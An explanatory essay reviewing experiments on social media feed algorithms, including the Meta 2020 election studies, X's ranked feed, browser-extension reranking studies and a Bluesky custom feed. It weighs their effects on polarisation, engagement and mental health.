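Companies decide which tests the public hears about, and they have little reason to publish failures. Pinterest mentioned only in passing, in a paper about something else, that more variety had reduced clicks and saves, and it gave no details of the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say that much industry practice remains private and that they could document some of it only because of leaks.

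Publishing only selected tests can exaggerate benefits even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a company tries 40 versions of a diversity rule, none of which has any real effect. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one of them will appear to increase engagement by chance. If the company launches that version and writes it up, readers will see only the successful test. A second test of that version with new users would usually expose the mistake, but readers seldom learn whether anybody ran one.

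Missing details make published results harder to check. Spotify withheld the number of podcast listeners for confidentiality, and Su and colleagues do not name their platform or say how many users were in each group. Pinterest's post reports a fall of "over 2%" without a margin of error.

Selective reporting affects the features a company keeps running less than the results it publishes. Pinterest has diversified its feed since 2021 and rebuilt the system in 2025, which took computing power and engineers' time. It probably would not have kept and rebuilt the system if people had used the app more without it.

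## Experiments that switch off parts of the feed algorithm

For a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta gave outside academics the final say over the papers and couldn't censor the findings, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2023) in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Companies seldom give outsiders this much control, though Meta did help shape the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the project's outside evaluator, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, as quoted by Prithvi Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

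Facebook showed an invitation at the top of people's feeds, and 193,880 users, 1.3% of those who saw it, agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers and left a control group's feeds unchanged. They surveyed all participants' political attitudes before and after the election.

Three of the experiments tested common complaints about feeds:

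- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, gives the samples as 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.
- The same team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of another group, drawn from the same pool of Facebook volunteers.
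- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, covers 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers lowered the ranking of everything from friends, Pages and groups on the user's own political side.

The table gives the results on Facebook. All the rows about posts refer to their share of the feed.

| | Chronological feed | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded sources |
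|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −21% | −5% | no significant change |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| Posts from the user's own side (53.7% in the control group) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from the other side (20.7% in the control group) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Affective polarisation | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

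The like-minded experiment used a different measure of untrustworthy sources. By that measure, such sources supplied 0.76% of the control group's posts, compared with 2.6% in the other two experiments.

### What people saw without ranking

The chronological feed reduced time on Facebook far more than the other two changes did. Volunteers with the ordinary feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. The chronological feed cut this to 37% more, a 21% drop in time spent. Some of the lost time went to competitors. Over the whole study, the chronological group spent about 2.2 extra hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube, or roughly five minutes a day in total.

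Dean Eckles (2023), a former Facebook employee, had guessed that the fall would be 8%, based partly on a leaked report on an earlier Facebook test. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles suggests that the loss may have compounded over three months. People who visit less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to visit. If so, a test of one or two weeks would have understated this loss too.

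The Facebook feed became more civil but contained more unreliable material. The share of uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% to 1.8%, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% to 4.4%. People also used Facebook less, but if the number of posts they saw fell in line with their time, they would still have seen about a third more untrustworthy posts each day. On Instagram, untrustworthy posts rose by 22% and uncivil posts didn't decrease.

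Removing engagement prediction also removes whatever the ranking did to demote bad posts. Ravi Iyer and Schroeder (2023) point out in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* that a chronological Facebook feed can include posts from every group and Page a person has joined, with no penalty for accounts that post constantly. They think a feed of original posts from friends, newest first, would perform very differently. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against simply switching off Facebook's ranking, but weaker evidence about chronological feeds that draw on fewer accounts.

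### Removing reshares and like-minded posts

The feed without reshares is roughly what a person would see if friction on sharing worked perfectly for everyone they followed. Untrustworthy posts fell by nearly a third, and time spent fell only slightly. But political news fell by more than half, because reshares had carried a lot of reliable news too. People's knowledge of recent news fell by 0.07 standard deviations, according to Cunningham (2023), who reviewed the three experiments in a blog post. Twitter's prompt to quote instead of repost also reduced the spread of news from reliable outlets at least as much as from unreliable ones.

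The like-minded experiment is closer to a diversity constraint on political viewpoint. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from like-minded sources as strongly as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, the average person saw 92 posts from their own side instead of 143. Some of the freed space went to the other side, but more went to sources with no clear political leaning. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%.

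People partly resisted the change by becoming more likely to react to each like-minded post they saw and less likely to react to each post from the other side. A ranking system that learned from those reactions would tend to bring the like-minded posts back, so a platform would have to keep the constraint permanently. A platform could probably sustain this, because neither the fall in time spent nor any change in the eight main political attitudes was statistically significant.

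Later papers from the project also found that changing what people saw did not measurably change their attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting exposure to such sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports the same for removing political ads for six weeks.

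The first of these results is less surprising given how little the researchers removed. Misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), calculates that Facebook users lost about three posts out of 250 a day. The researchers also counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice, so falsehoods from other sources stayed in the feed. Nearly 80% of the untrustworthy material went to 23% of Facebook accounts. The researchers found no effect among the heaviest consumers either, but their estimates for that group are less precise.

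### Switching X's ranking on

The Meta experiments all took something away from people already used to a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, without X's cooperation. In summer 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The survey company YouGov recruited 4,965 Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers paid them to keep to one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks.

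Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment moved about half of each group to the other feed. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching ranking on for the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The combined index covers all the questions on policy and current events.

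| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Combined index of political attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

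All the effects of switching ranking on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were. For example, 25% of people moved to the ranked feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable on several grounds, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift came almost entirely from Republicans and independents, though Gauthier and colleagues say the sample is too small to compare political groups reliably.

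A small sample can't explain why switching ranking off had no effect. That part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other part, and its estimate for the combined index is precise enough to rule out a leftward shift close to 0.12.

The engagement figures are self-reported, so they can't be compared with Facebook's recorded minutes. Participants were also paid to stay on their assigned feed, which would hide some of the annoyance that might have made them leave.

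The shift towards conservative positions may be specific to X in 2023, when its ranking promoted conservative posts and activists and demoted news organisations. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that ranking for engagement could push opinion in another direction where other political material draws the most attention.

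### Why switching it off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows someone a post from an activist they have never heard of. They follow the activist, whose posts then also appear in their chronological feed. Switching the ranking off stops it from showing them more unfamiliar activists, but they still follow the ones they found through it.

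Their data fit this explanation. Among participants who shared their X usernames, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched ranking off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

The researchers also used a browser extension to record each person's chronological feed, which ranking can't directly alter, whichever feed the person was using. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched ranking on than for people who hadn't. There was no such difference before the experiment. The evidence is thin because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and perhaps 150 of them had started with the chronological feed.

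People had also chosen their original feeds. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other and still found the asymmetry, but they can't rule out differences in personality. People who bother to turn ranking off might respond to it differently when it comes back. A better test would be to switch ranking on for a group of people, switch it off some weeks later, and check whether their new opinions lasted.

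If the explanation is right, Meta's chronological-feed experiment, like an audit, did not measure whatever the ranking had already done to volunteers' networks and opinions. Most volunteers had probably spent years joining groups and following Pages under a ranked feed. A platform that wanted to prevent such effects might achieve more by changing new users' feeds than by changing established users' feeds, though neither experiment tested this.

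The argument may not hold for Facebook. X's ranked feed adds many posts from accounts people don't follow, whereas Nyhan and colleagues describe social media feeds as typically limited to accounts that users already follow. A feed of that kind would introduce users to fewer new accounts. If years of ranking had built up an effect, the results might also vary with how long people had been on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign of this, but tests on subgroups could easily miss a difference.

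The argument also can't explain the missing effect on affective polarisation, because switching ranking on didn't change it either in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that feelings about the parties are too fixed to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current war or investigation are easier to influence.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the ranking. One such experiment, in 2018, reduced an index of political polarisation. Cunningham shows that this effect halves and is no longer statistically significant if the index leaves out a question about whether people had seen news that helped them understand each party. The experiment also found no significant effect on either of its two measures of affective polarisation, so it adds little support.

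### Facebook's emergency measures

A separate dispute concerns what the control group saw. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* describes them as attempts to slow viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more heavily. Guess and colleagues' paper on the chronological feed didn't report them.

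Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised the problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment. They used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of links to more than a thousand news outlets, and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until the following March. They argue that the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed unusually little news from untrustworthy outlets, and that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

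The size of the problem depends on how long the measures were in force, and the exact dates of most of them aren't public. Suppose they cut untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed by 24% and didn't affect the chronological feed. If they began on election day, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the chronological feed would have raised the share of untrustworthy posts by about 46% compared with ordinary ranking, instead of the reported 69%. If they covered the whole experiment, the figure would be 28%. In both cases the chronological feed still contains more untrustworthy posts, but the difference is considerably smaller than reported.

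The 24% is uncertain, partly because Bagchi and colleagues used outlets' ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly faulted. The election may also have produced a surge of false claims, in which case the 24% understates the measures' effect.

*Science* published the letter in September 2024 with a reply from the original researchers, according to Courthouse News. The journal's editors added an editorial. According to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, they wrote that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions. The researchers had already acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

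The random assignment is still valid despite this objection. Both groups lived through the same election, so the difference between them fairly measures what the chronological feed did in those months. But the researchers ran the post-election surveys while Facebook was probably still suppressing some of the most inflammatory material. A comparison with Facebook's normal ranking might have shown a larger difference in attitudes, but nobody can run that comparison now.

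The dispute also exposes a weakness in any experiment on a live platform. Researchers commit to their methods in advance, but companies don't have to announce changes to the ranking. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are watching. Gauthier and colleagues, who worked independently of X, say it could have changed its ranking during their study without their knowledge.

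### What an experiment on individuals leaves out

Changing one person's feed doesn't change their friends' feeds, so, as in Twitter's internal audit, people with a chronological feed still saw what friends had found through the ranked one. This spillover would tend to hide an effect of ranking on society as a whole.

Ravi Iyer, who spent more than four years at Meta, and Schroeder think the largest effects of ranking may come from how politicians and publishers respond to it. If ranking rewards divisive posts, they have a reason to write more of them, and everybody sees those posts whichever feed they use. An experiment on a few thousand readers doesn't change that incentive. A proper test would need to assign whole communities to different feeds for years, which Iyer and Schroeder accept is impossible.

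The length and timing of the experiments also matter. They ran for three months, but the post-election surveys began after only six weeks. People had formed their political views over decades, from many sources besides Facebook, and a bitter presidential contest may be an especially hard time to change them.

Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times the effect of changing one user's feed for a few weeks. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. The Meta experiments could not rule out effects of up to about 0.03 standard deviations, and 20 times that is 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the growth. A tiny effect in an experiment could therefore be compatible with a large one across the country.

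Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries adopted the same platforms without a similar trend. He also estimates that Americans get only about a quarter of their political news from social media. He considers this evidence more informative than the Meta experiments.

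The experiments were also slightly too small to reliably detect the effects that now seem realistic. Guess and colleagues designed theirs to have a good chance of detecting a change in affective polarisation of 0.032 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues later reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations by reranking feeds. If a good chance means the usual 80%, the chronological-feed experiment would have missed an effect of 0.027 about one time in three.

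The three null results differ in which effects they rule out. Eckles gives the plausible range for the like-minded experiment as a reduction of 0.031 to an increase of 0.013, so the benefit could be as large as the one Stray and colleagues found. For the feed without reshares, the range is a reduction of 0.005 to an increase of 0.030. Any reduction in hostility between the parties from removing reshares was therefore almost certainly smaller among these volunteers than the one Stray and colleagues found, and hostility may have increased slightly.

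Before seeing the results, Eckles predicted that no effect on attitudes would exceed 0.02 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of that size.

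## Independent experiments that rerank the feed

The Meta and X experiments tested feeds that the platforms already offered or could create by switching something off. To test a ranking that no platform offers, outside researchers have to build it and show it to real users. Most have done this with a browser extension, a small program added to Chrome or a similar browser. Li and Gao could only simulate how readers would respond to their reply threshold, but an extension can record what readers do.

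### How an extension changes a feed

Researchers can use a browser extension to rerank a user's X feed with the user's permission but without X's. When the user opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends the text to the researchers' server, which scores each post, reorders them and sends them back. The page then displays the posts as if X had chosen that order.

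Scoring posts used to be the hard part of reranking a feed, because a list of rude words can find insults but will miss a polite argument for ignoring an election result. Large language models can compare a post with a written description of what to look for, fast enough to do it while the page loads.

Stray and colleagues estimate that the extra step delays the page by one or two seconds on most platforms. They imposed the same delay on the control group, whose posts went through the same step but came back in their original order. They also phased in the delay over two weeks before any reranking began, so that a suddenly slower page wouldn't drive people out of the study. The delay is a form of friction, so both groups may have used the platforms less than usual, but it shouldn't distort the comparison between them.

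These extensions can reorder only the posts that the platform has already selected, usually the first 50 or so. If none of those posts is constructive, the researchers have to insert posts from elsewhere. The extensions also work only on computers, so participants saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

### Moving hostile posts down or up

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts people saw on X. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives most of the details.

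A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other side
- a biased reading of politically disputed facts

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a third of the political posts in people's feeds met that threshold, or roughly one in ten of all posts.

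Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days of ordinary feeds, the researchers spent a week pushing hostile posts far down the feeds of one treated group and adding extra hostile posts to the feeds of the other. They took the added posts from other participants' feeds and matched them to each person's politics. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a feeling thermometer, both in short surveys that appeared among the posts and on the day after the experiment.

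| Effect compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

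The estimates of the effect on warmth are imprecise. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the effect on the day after was plausibly anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which is close to zero at one end and about twice the estimate at the other. But the two experiments had different participants and both moved feelings in the predicted direction, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

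Surprisingly, adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. Chance could explain this, given the wide ranges, but so could the content of the posts. The added posts came from the reader's own side and so mostly attacked the other party, whereas the removed posts would have included attacks on the reader's own party. An extra attack on the other party might cool a reader's feelings towards it more than the average hostile post does.

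These results differ from the Meta experiments, which found no effect on affective polarisation. Meta's academic partners changed broad features of the feed, such as its order or the number of like-minded sources, and left many hostile posts in place, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted those posts. They also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened, and measured feelings after one week. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey, and no one tested whether the increase in warmth lasted.

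The effect on use is less clear. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts and expected any real effect to be small, but some of their estimates were larger. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Those are relative falls of 16% and 38%, which a study of this size could easily fail to confirm. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and left fewer likes. Demoting hostile posts probably reduced use of X slightly over a week.

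### Five algorithms on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested more kinds of ranking for much longer. Their project, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, began as a contest in which researchers proposed algorithms and a panel of academics judged them. Three winning entries went into the experiment alongside two simpler algorithms that the organisers chose:

- *Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by how "bridging" they are. Software from Google's Jigsaw unit scores them for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
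- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* does the same but subtracts points for qualities such as insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict what people expect of each party. One example in its instructions was Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* replaces political posts with others that a language model expects both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable.
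- *Add News* inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets, matched to topics the person already sees, until they make up as much as 15% of the feed.

The difference between the first two algorithms comes down to a short formula. *Uprank Bridging* uses only the average bridging score, *B*. The other algorithm calculates

Score = B − ½M − ½T

where *M* combines the scores for fearmongering, stereotyping and blame, and *T* is the average for toxic language. Take two invented posts. A calm argument scores 0.5 for *B* and 0.1 for both *M* and *T*, and a furious personal story scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first algorithm puts the furious story on top, by 0.6 to 0.5. The second puts the calm argument on top, by 0.40 to 0.05.

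Participants used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer for at least 30% of their time on social media. The extension changed their feeds on all three platforms at once. The researchers surveyed them when they joined, just before the November 2024 election, and again in January 2025.

The table shows the effect of each algorithm compared with the control group. An asterisk marks statistically significant results. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes per day.

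| Algorithm | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
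| Reported for all five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

### How solid is the fall in polarisation?

All five algorithms reduced polarisation in the sample, which makes the combined result more convincing. A combined result this strong would occur by chance in about one in 40 tests, and the researchers measured ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. But four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarisation, so this wasn't a chance result picked from a set of unrelated measures.

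The 1.5-degree fall in the thermometer gap is less certain than the fall in the index because, on its own, it is just short of statistical significance. The index also includes questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party.

The 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is the change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues compare with it is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other. About half of the change in the gap seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so the Ranking Challenge's effect on warmth towards the other party was probably under one degree. It is debatable whether liking your own party less is a benefit.

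The experiment ran for about six months, but the polarisation figure reflects a shorter period. The three contest-winning algorithms started in October and didn't reach Facebook until 21 October, so some people answered the pre-election survey after little more than a week of changes there. By the January survey, the algorithms had been running for about three or four months. That is still far longer than Piccardi's one-week experiment, and the effect hadn't obviously worn off.

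The algorithms had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even *Add News* didn't improve people's knowledge. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

*Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation the most, but the differences between the algorithms could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. Comparing the two Jigsaw-based algorithms weakly suggests that demoting hostile posts matters as well as promoting friendly ones, which would fit Piccardi and colleagues' results.

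### "Without sacrificing engagement"?

The full title of the Ranking Challenge paper ends with "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". Participants spent very little time on these platforms to begin with, at least on their computers, so a change of 20 seconds a day is less negligible than it sounds. The averages below count everyone in the analysis, including people who didn't use the platform.

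| Platform | Average minutes per day | Reported change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 | −0.37 | −7% |
| X | 3.0 | +0.32 | +11% |
| Reddit | 1.8 | −0.20 | −11% |

Facebook and Reddit would consider these losses serious. When the 2020 Meta experiment removed every reshared post from people's feeds, their time on Facebook fell by only 5%. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2%, which was not quite significant, so the title is defensible for the platforms as a group. But each company cares about its own platform, and the algorithms reduced engagement on two of the three.

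Stray and colleagues also present the reported averages as the effect of all five algorithms, but the averages match the effect of the two Jigsaw-based ones to within about a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of all five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The likely cause is that the analysis compared treated and control users who had joined on the same day and, on a given date, were equally far into the experiment. For most control users, time in the experiment was counted from early September, when the two Jigsaw-based algorithms began, so hardly any were at the same stage as people with the three algorithms that started in October.

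The polarisation figure doesn't have this problem, so the paper's headline combines a fall in polarisation across five algorithms with changes in time spent that seem to come from only two. Together, those two reduced polarisation by 0.029 standard deviations, which isn't quite statistically significant.

*Diverse Approval*, which chooses posts that both parties would like, is about as close to the idea of bridging as an algorithm can get. It cut time on X by half a minute a day, or 17%, and had no significant effect on polarisation. But a reader who saw only the headline figures would think that bridging algorithms increase time on X.

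The increase on X also came from a small group. About nine-tenths of the daily records belonged to people who had previously used X for no more than five minutes a week. Among them, time on X didn't rise, and total time on the three platforms fell significantly. The regular X users must therefore have spent an average of roughly three extra minutes a day on it. Time on X varied so much from person to person that a few heavy users could strongly influence the result. The researchers calculated their margins of error with a method that gains precision from many days of data. If a few heavy users changed their habits for months for reasons unrelated to the experiment, that method could make the estimate look more certain than it is.

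In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge organisers say they don't know why time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X. X's ranking may be further than the other two from the one that would keep people longest. Or people may have moved some of their time from one platform to another, since all three feeds changed at once. In that case, a company that was alone in adopting one of these algorithms might see a different effect.

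The missing phone data add to the uncertainty. Someone who disliked the new Facebook feed on their laptop could open the old one on their phone, and the extension would record a drop in Facebook use even though the person hadn't left. The organisers argue that a platform would reduce polarisation more than they did, because it could change feeds on phones and creators would start writing for the new ranking. That seems reasonable, but changing the feed on every phone could also lead people to spend even less time on the platform.

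Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, with fewer useful or meaningful moments and more content they considered bad for the world. The index of these experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a larger change than the change in polarisation. Most of the fall came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and news can be depressing. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* has the most attractive results, with less polarisation and no significant harm to people's experience.

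None of this measures retention, and dropout from a study can't show whether any of the algorithms would drive users away from a platform. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the study's requirements, including keeping it for at least a week, and 3,739 completed the final survey. People in the treated and control groups dropped out at nearly the same rate, so the losses probably didn't bias the comparison. But the people who remained are an unusual group, and the researchers had to approach more than 250,000 people to find them.

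### A custom feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds that its users can choose, so researchers can write the whole algorithm instead of reordering posts that a company's algorithm has already selected. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Finkel and colleagues, 2026) tested three such feeds during the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. *Nature* reviewed the plan before the study began, which made it harder for the researchers to change their research question after seeing the results.

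Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

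Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The amplification doubled within weeks on one platform, which is another sign that audits go out of date quickly. However, the researchers tested their own imitation of engagement ranking, and the real systems at X or Facebook could amplify outrage more or less.

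People with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, a different misjudgment from the one the researchers had expected. Their posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-ranked one and gave them a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable. Its three changes were tested together, so we can't tell which of them worked. Demoting people who post constantly might have been enough by itself, since a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. This matters because, unlike the other two changes, limiting frequent posters doesn't require judging what they say.

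After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked one. MediaCat's *Study* reports that Brady sees the results as evidence against the fear that users would get bored and leave. But Brady and colleagues told participants that the study required them to use Bluesky for eight weeks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stayed anyway. Greater enjoyment is only an encouraging sign for retention. Another limitation is that Bluesky's users lean left, and many may have joined to get away from the hostility on X.

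### Hiding toxic posts altogether

All the experiments so far either left most hostile posts somewhere in the feed or replaced them with something else. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid them, and the posts below moved up. Their extension removed posts and comments from Facebook, X and Reddit if Jigsaw's Perspective software predicted that at least a third of people would call them toxic.

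The treatment lasted six weeks and reduced the toxic share of what people saw from 7.8% to almost nothing. It also increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, which amounts to 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire and 1.0 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire.

Part of the control group had a similar amount of content removed at random, and their mental health didn't change. The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular, not from gaps in the conversation or a faulty page. The result was similar in two separate periods, during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025.

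Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people lost a sense of connection. A friend's angry post is unpleasant, but it tells you what your friend is upset about. Treated participants became 0.34 standard deviations lonelier. The harm was larger for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary acquaintances and fewer from celebrities and organisations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics and seldom know one another. Most of the hidden political posts also came from the user's own side, so people may have felt that their allies had gone quiet.

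This explanation fits the data, but parts of it rest on small groups. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 remained in the main analysis, and the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first round's six-week survey. They report that the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, which is surprisingly large. If everyone's symptoms had risen by 0.15 standard deviations, one would expect that share to rise by about 5 points. Chance may have inflated the 12-point figure, so the average change is a better guide.

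Demoting toxic posts may not have the same effect as hiding them. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had almost no effect on well-being, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. That algorithm moved posts by an average of 15 places in a batch of 50, so users could still see a friend's angry post. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions about mental health.

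The trial didn't measure the effect on use, because it had no record of people's habits before the hiding began. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by some of the same researchers as causal evidence that toxic posts get more engagement. If so, hiding such posts would reduce activity on a platform to some extent, as well as making some users lonelier.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead add friction by labeling toxic posts and letting each user decide whether to open them. This would keep the social information available while sparing people who don't want to read the posts. It would also annoy people who open every labeled post, and they might soon stop reading the labels, as with other prompts. Nobody has tested this approach in this setting.

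### Who decides what counts as hostile?

Each of these algorithms needs a definition of a good or bad post. A language model can apply the definition to millions of posts, but people have to write it. Piccardi and colleagues took theirs from political science. They used the approach from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023), which turned survey measures of antidemocratic attitudes into instructions for ranking posts.

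Borrowing an established measure helps because other researchers have already tested and criticised it, and because it wasn't written to favour one party's posts. Piccardi and colleagues found similar effects on Democrats and Republicans. But a question that measures a person's attitudes well may be a poor reason to demote a post. In *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025), one example of a polarising post is a call to imprison members of the opposing party. If a politician has taken bribes, the same call is a reasonable demand for justice, and the text of the post won't always show whether the call is justified. Requiring a post to express four of the eight attitudes before demoting it prevents some of these mistakes.

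Researchers usually check a classifier by testing whether it agrees with human raters. Agreement shows that the software applies the definition consistently, but not that the definition is good. Human raters also disagree with each other. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' extension used a threshold of one-third, so it could hide a post that two out of three people would consider acceptable.

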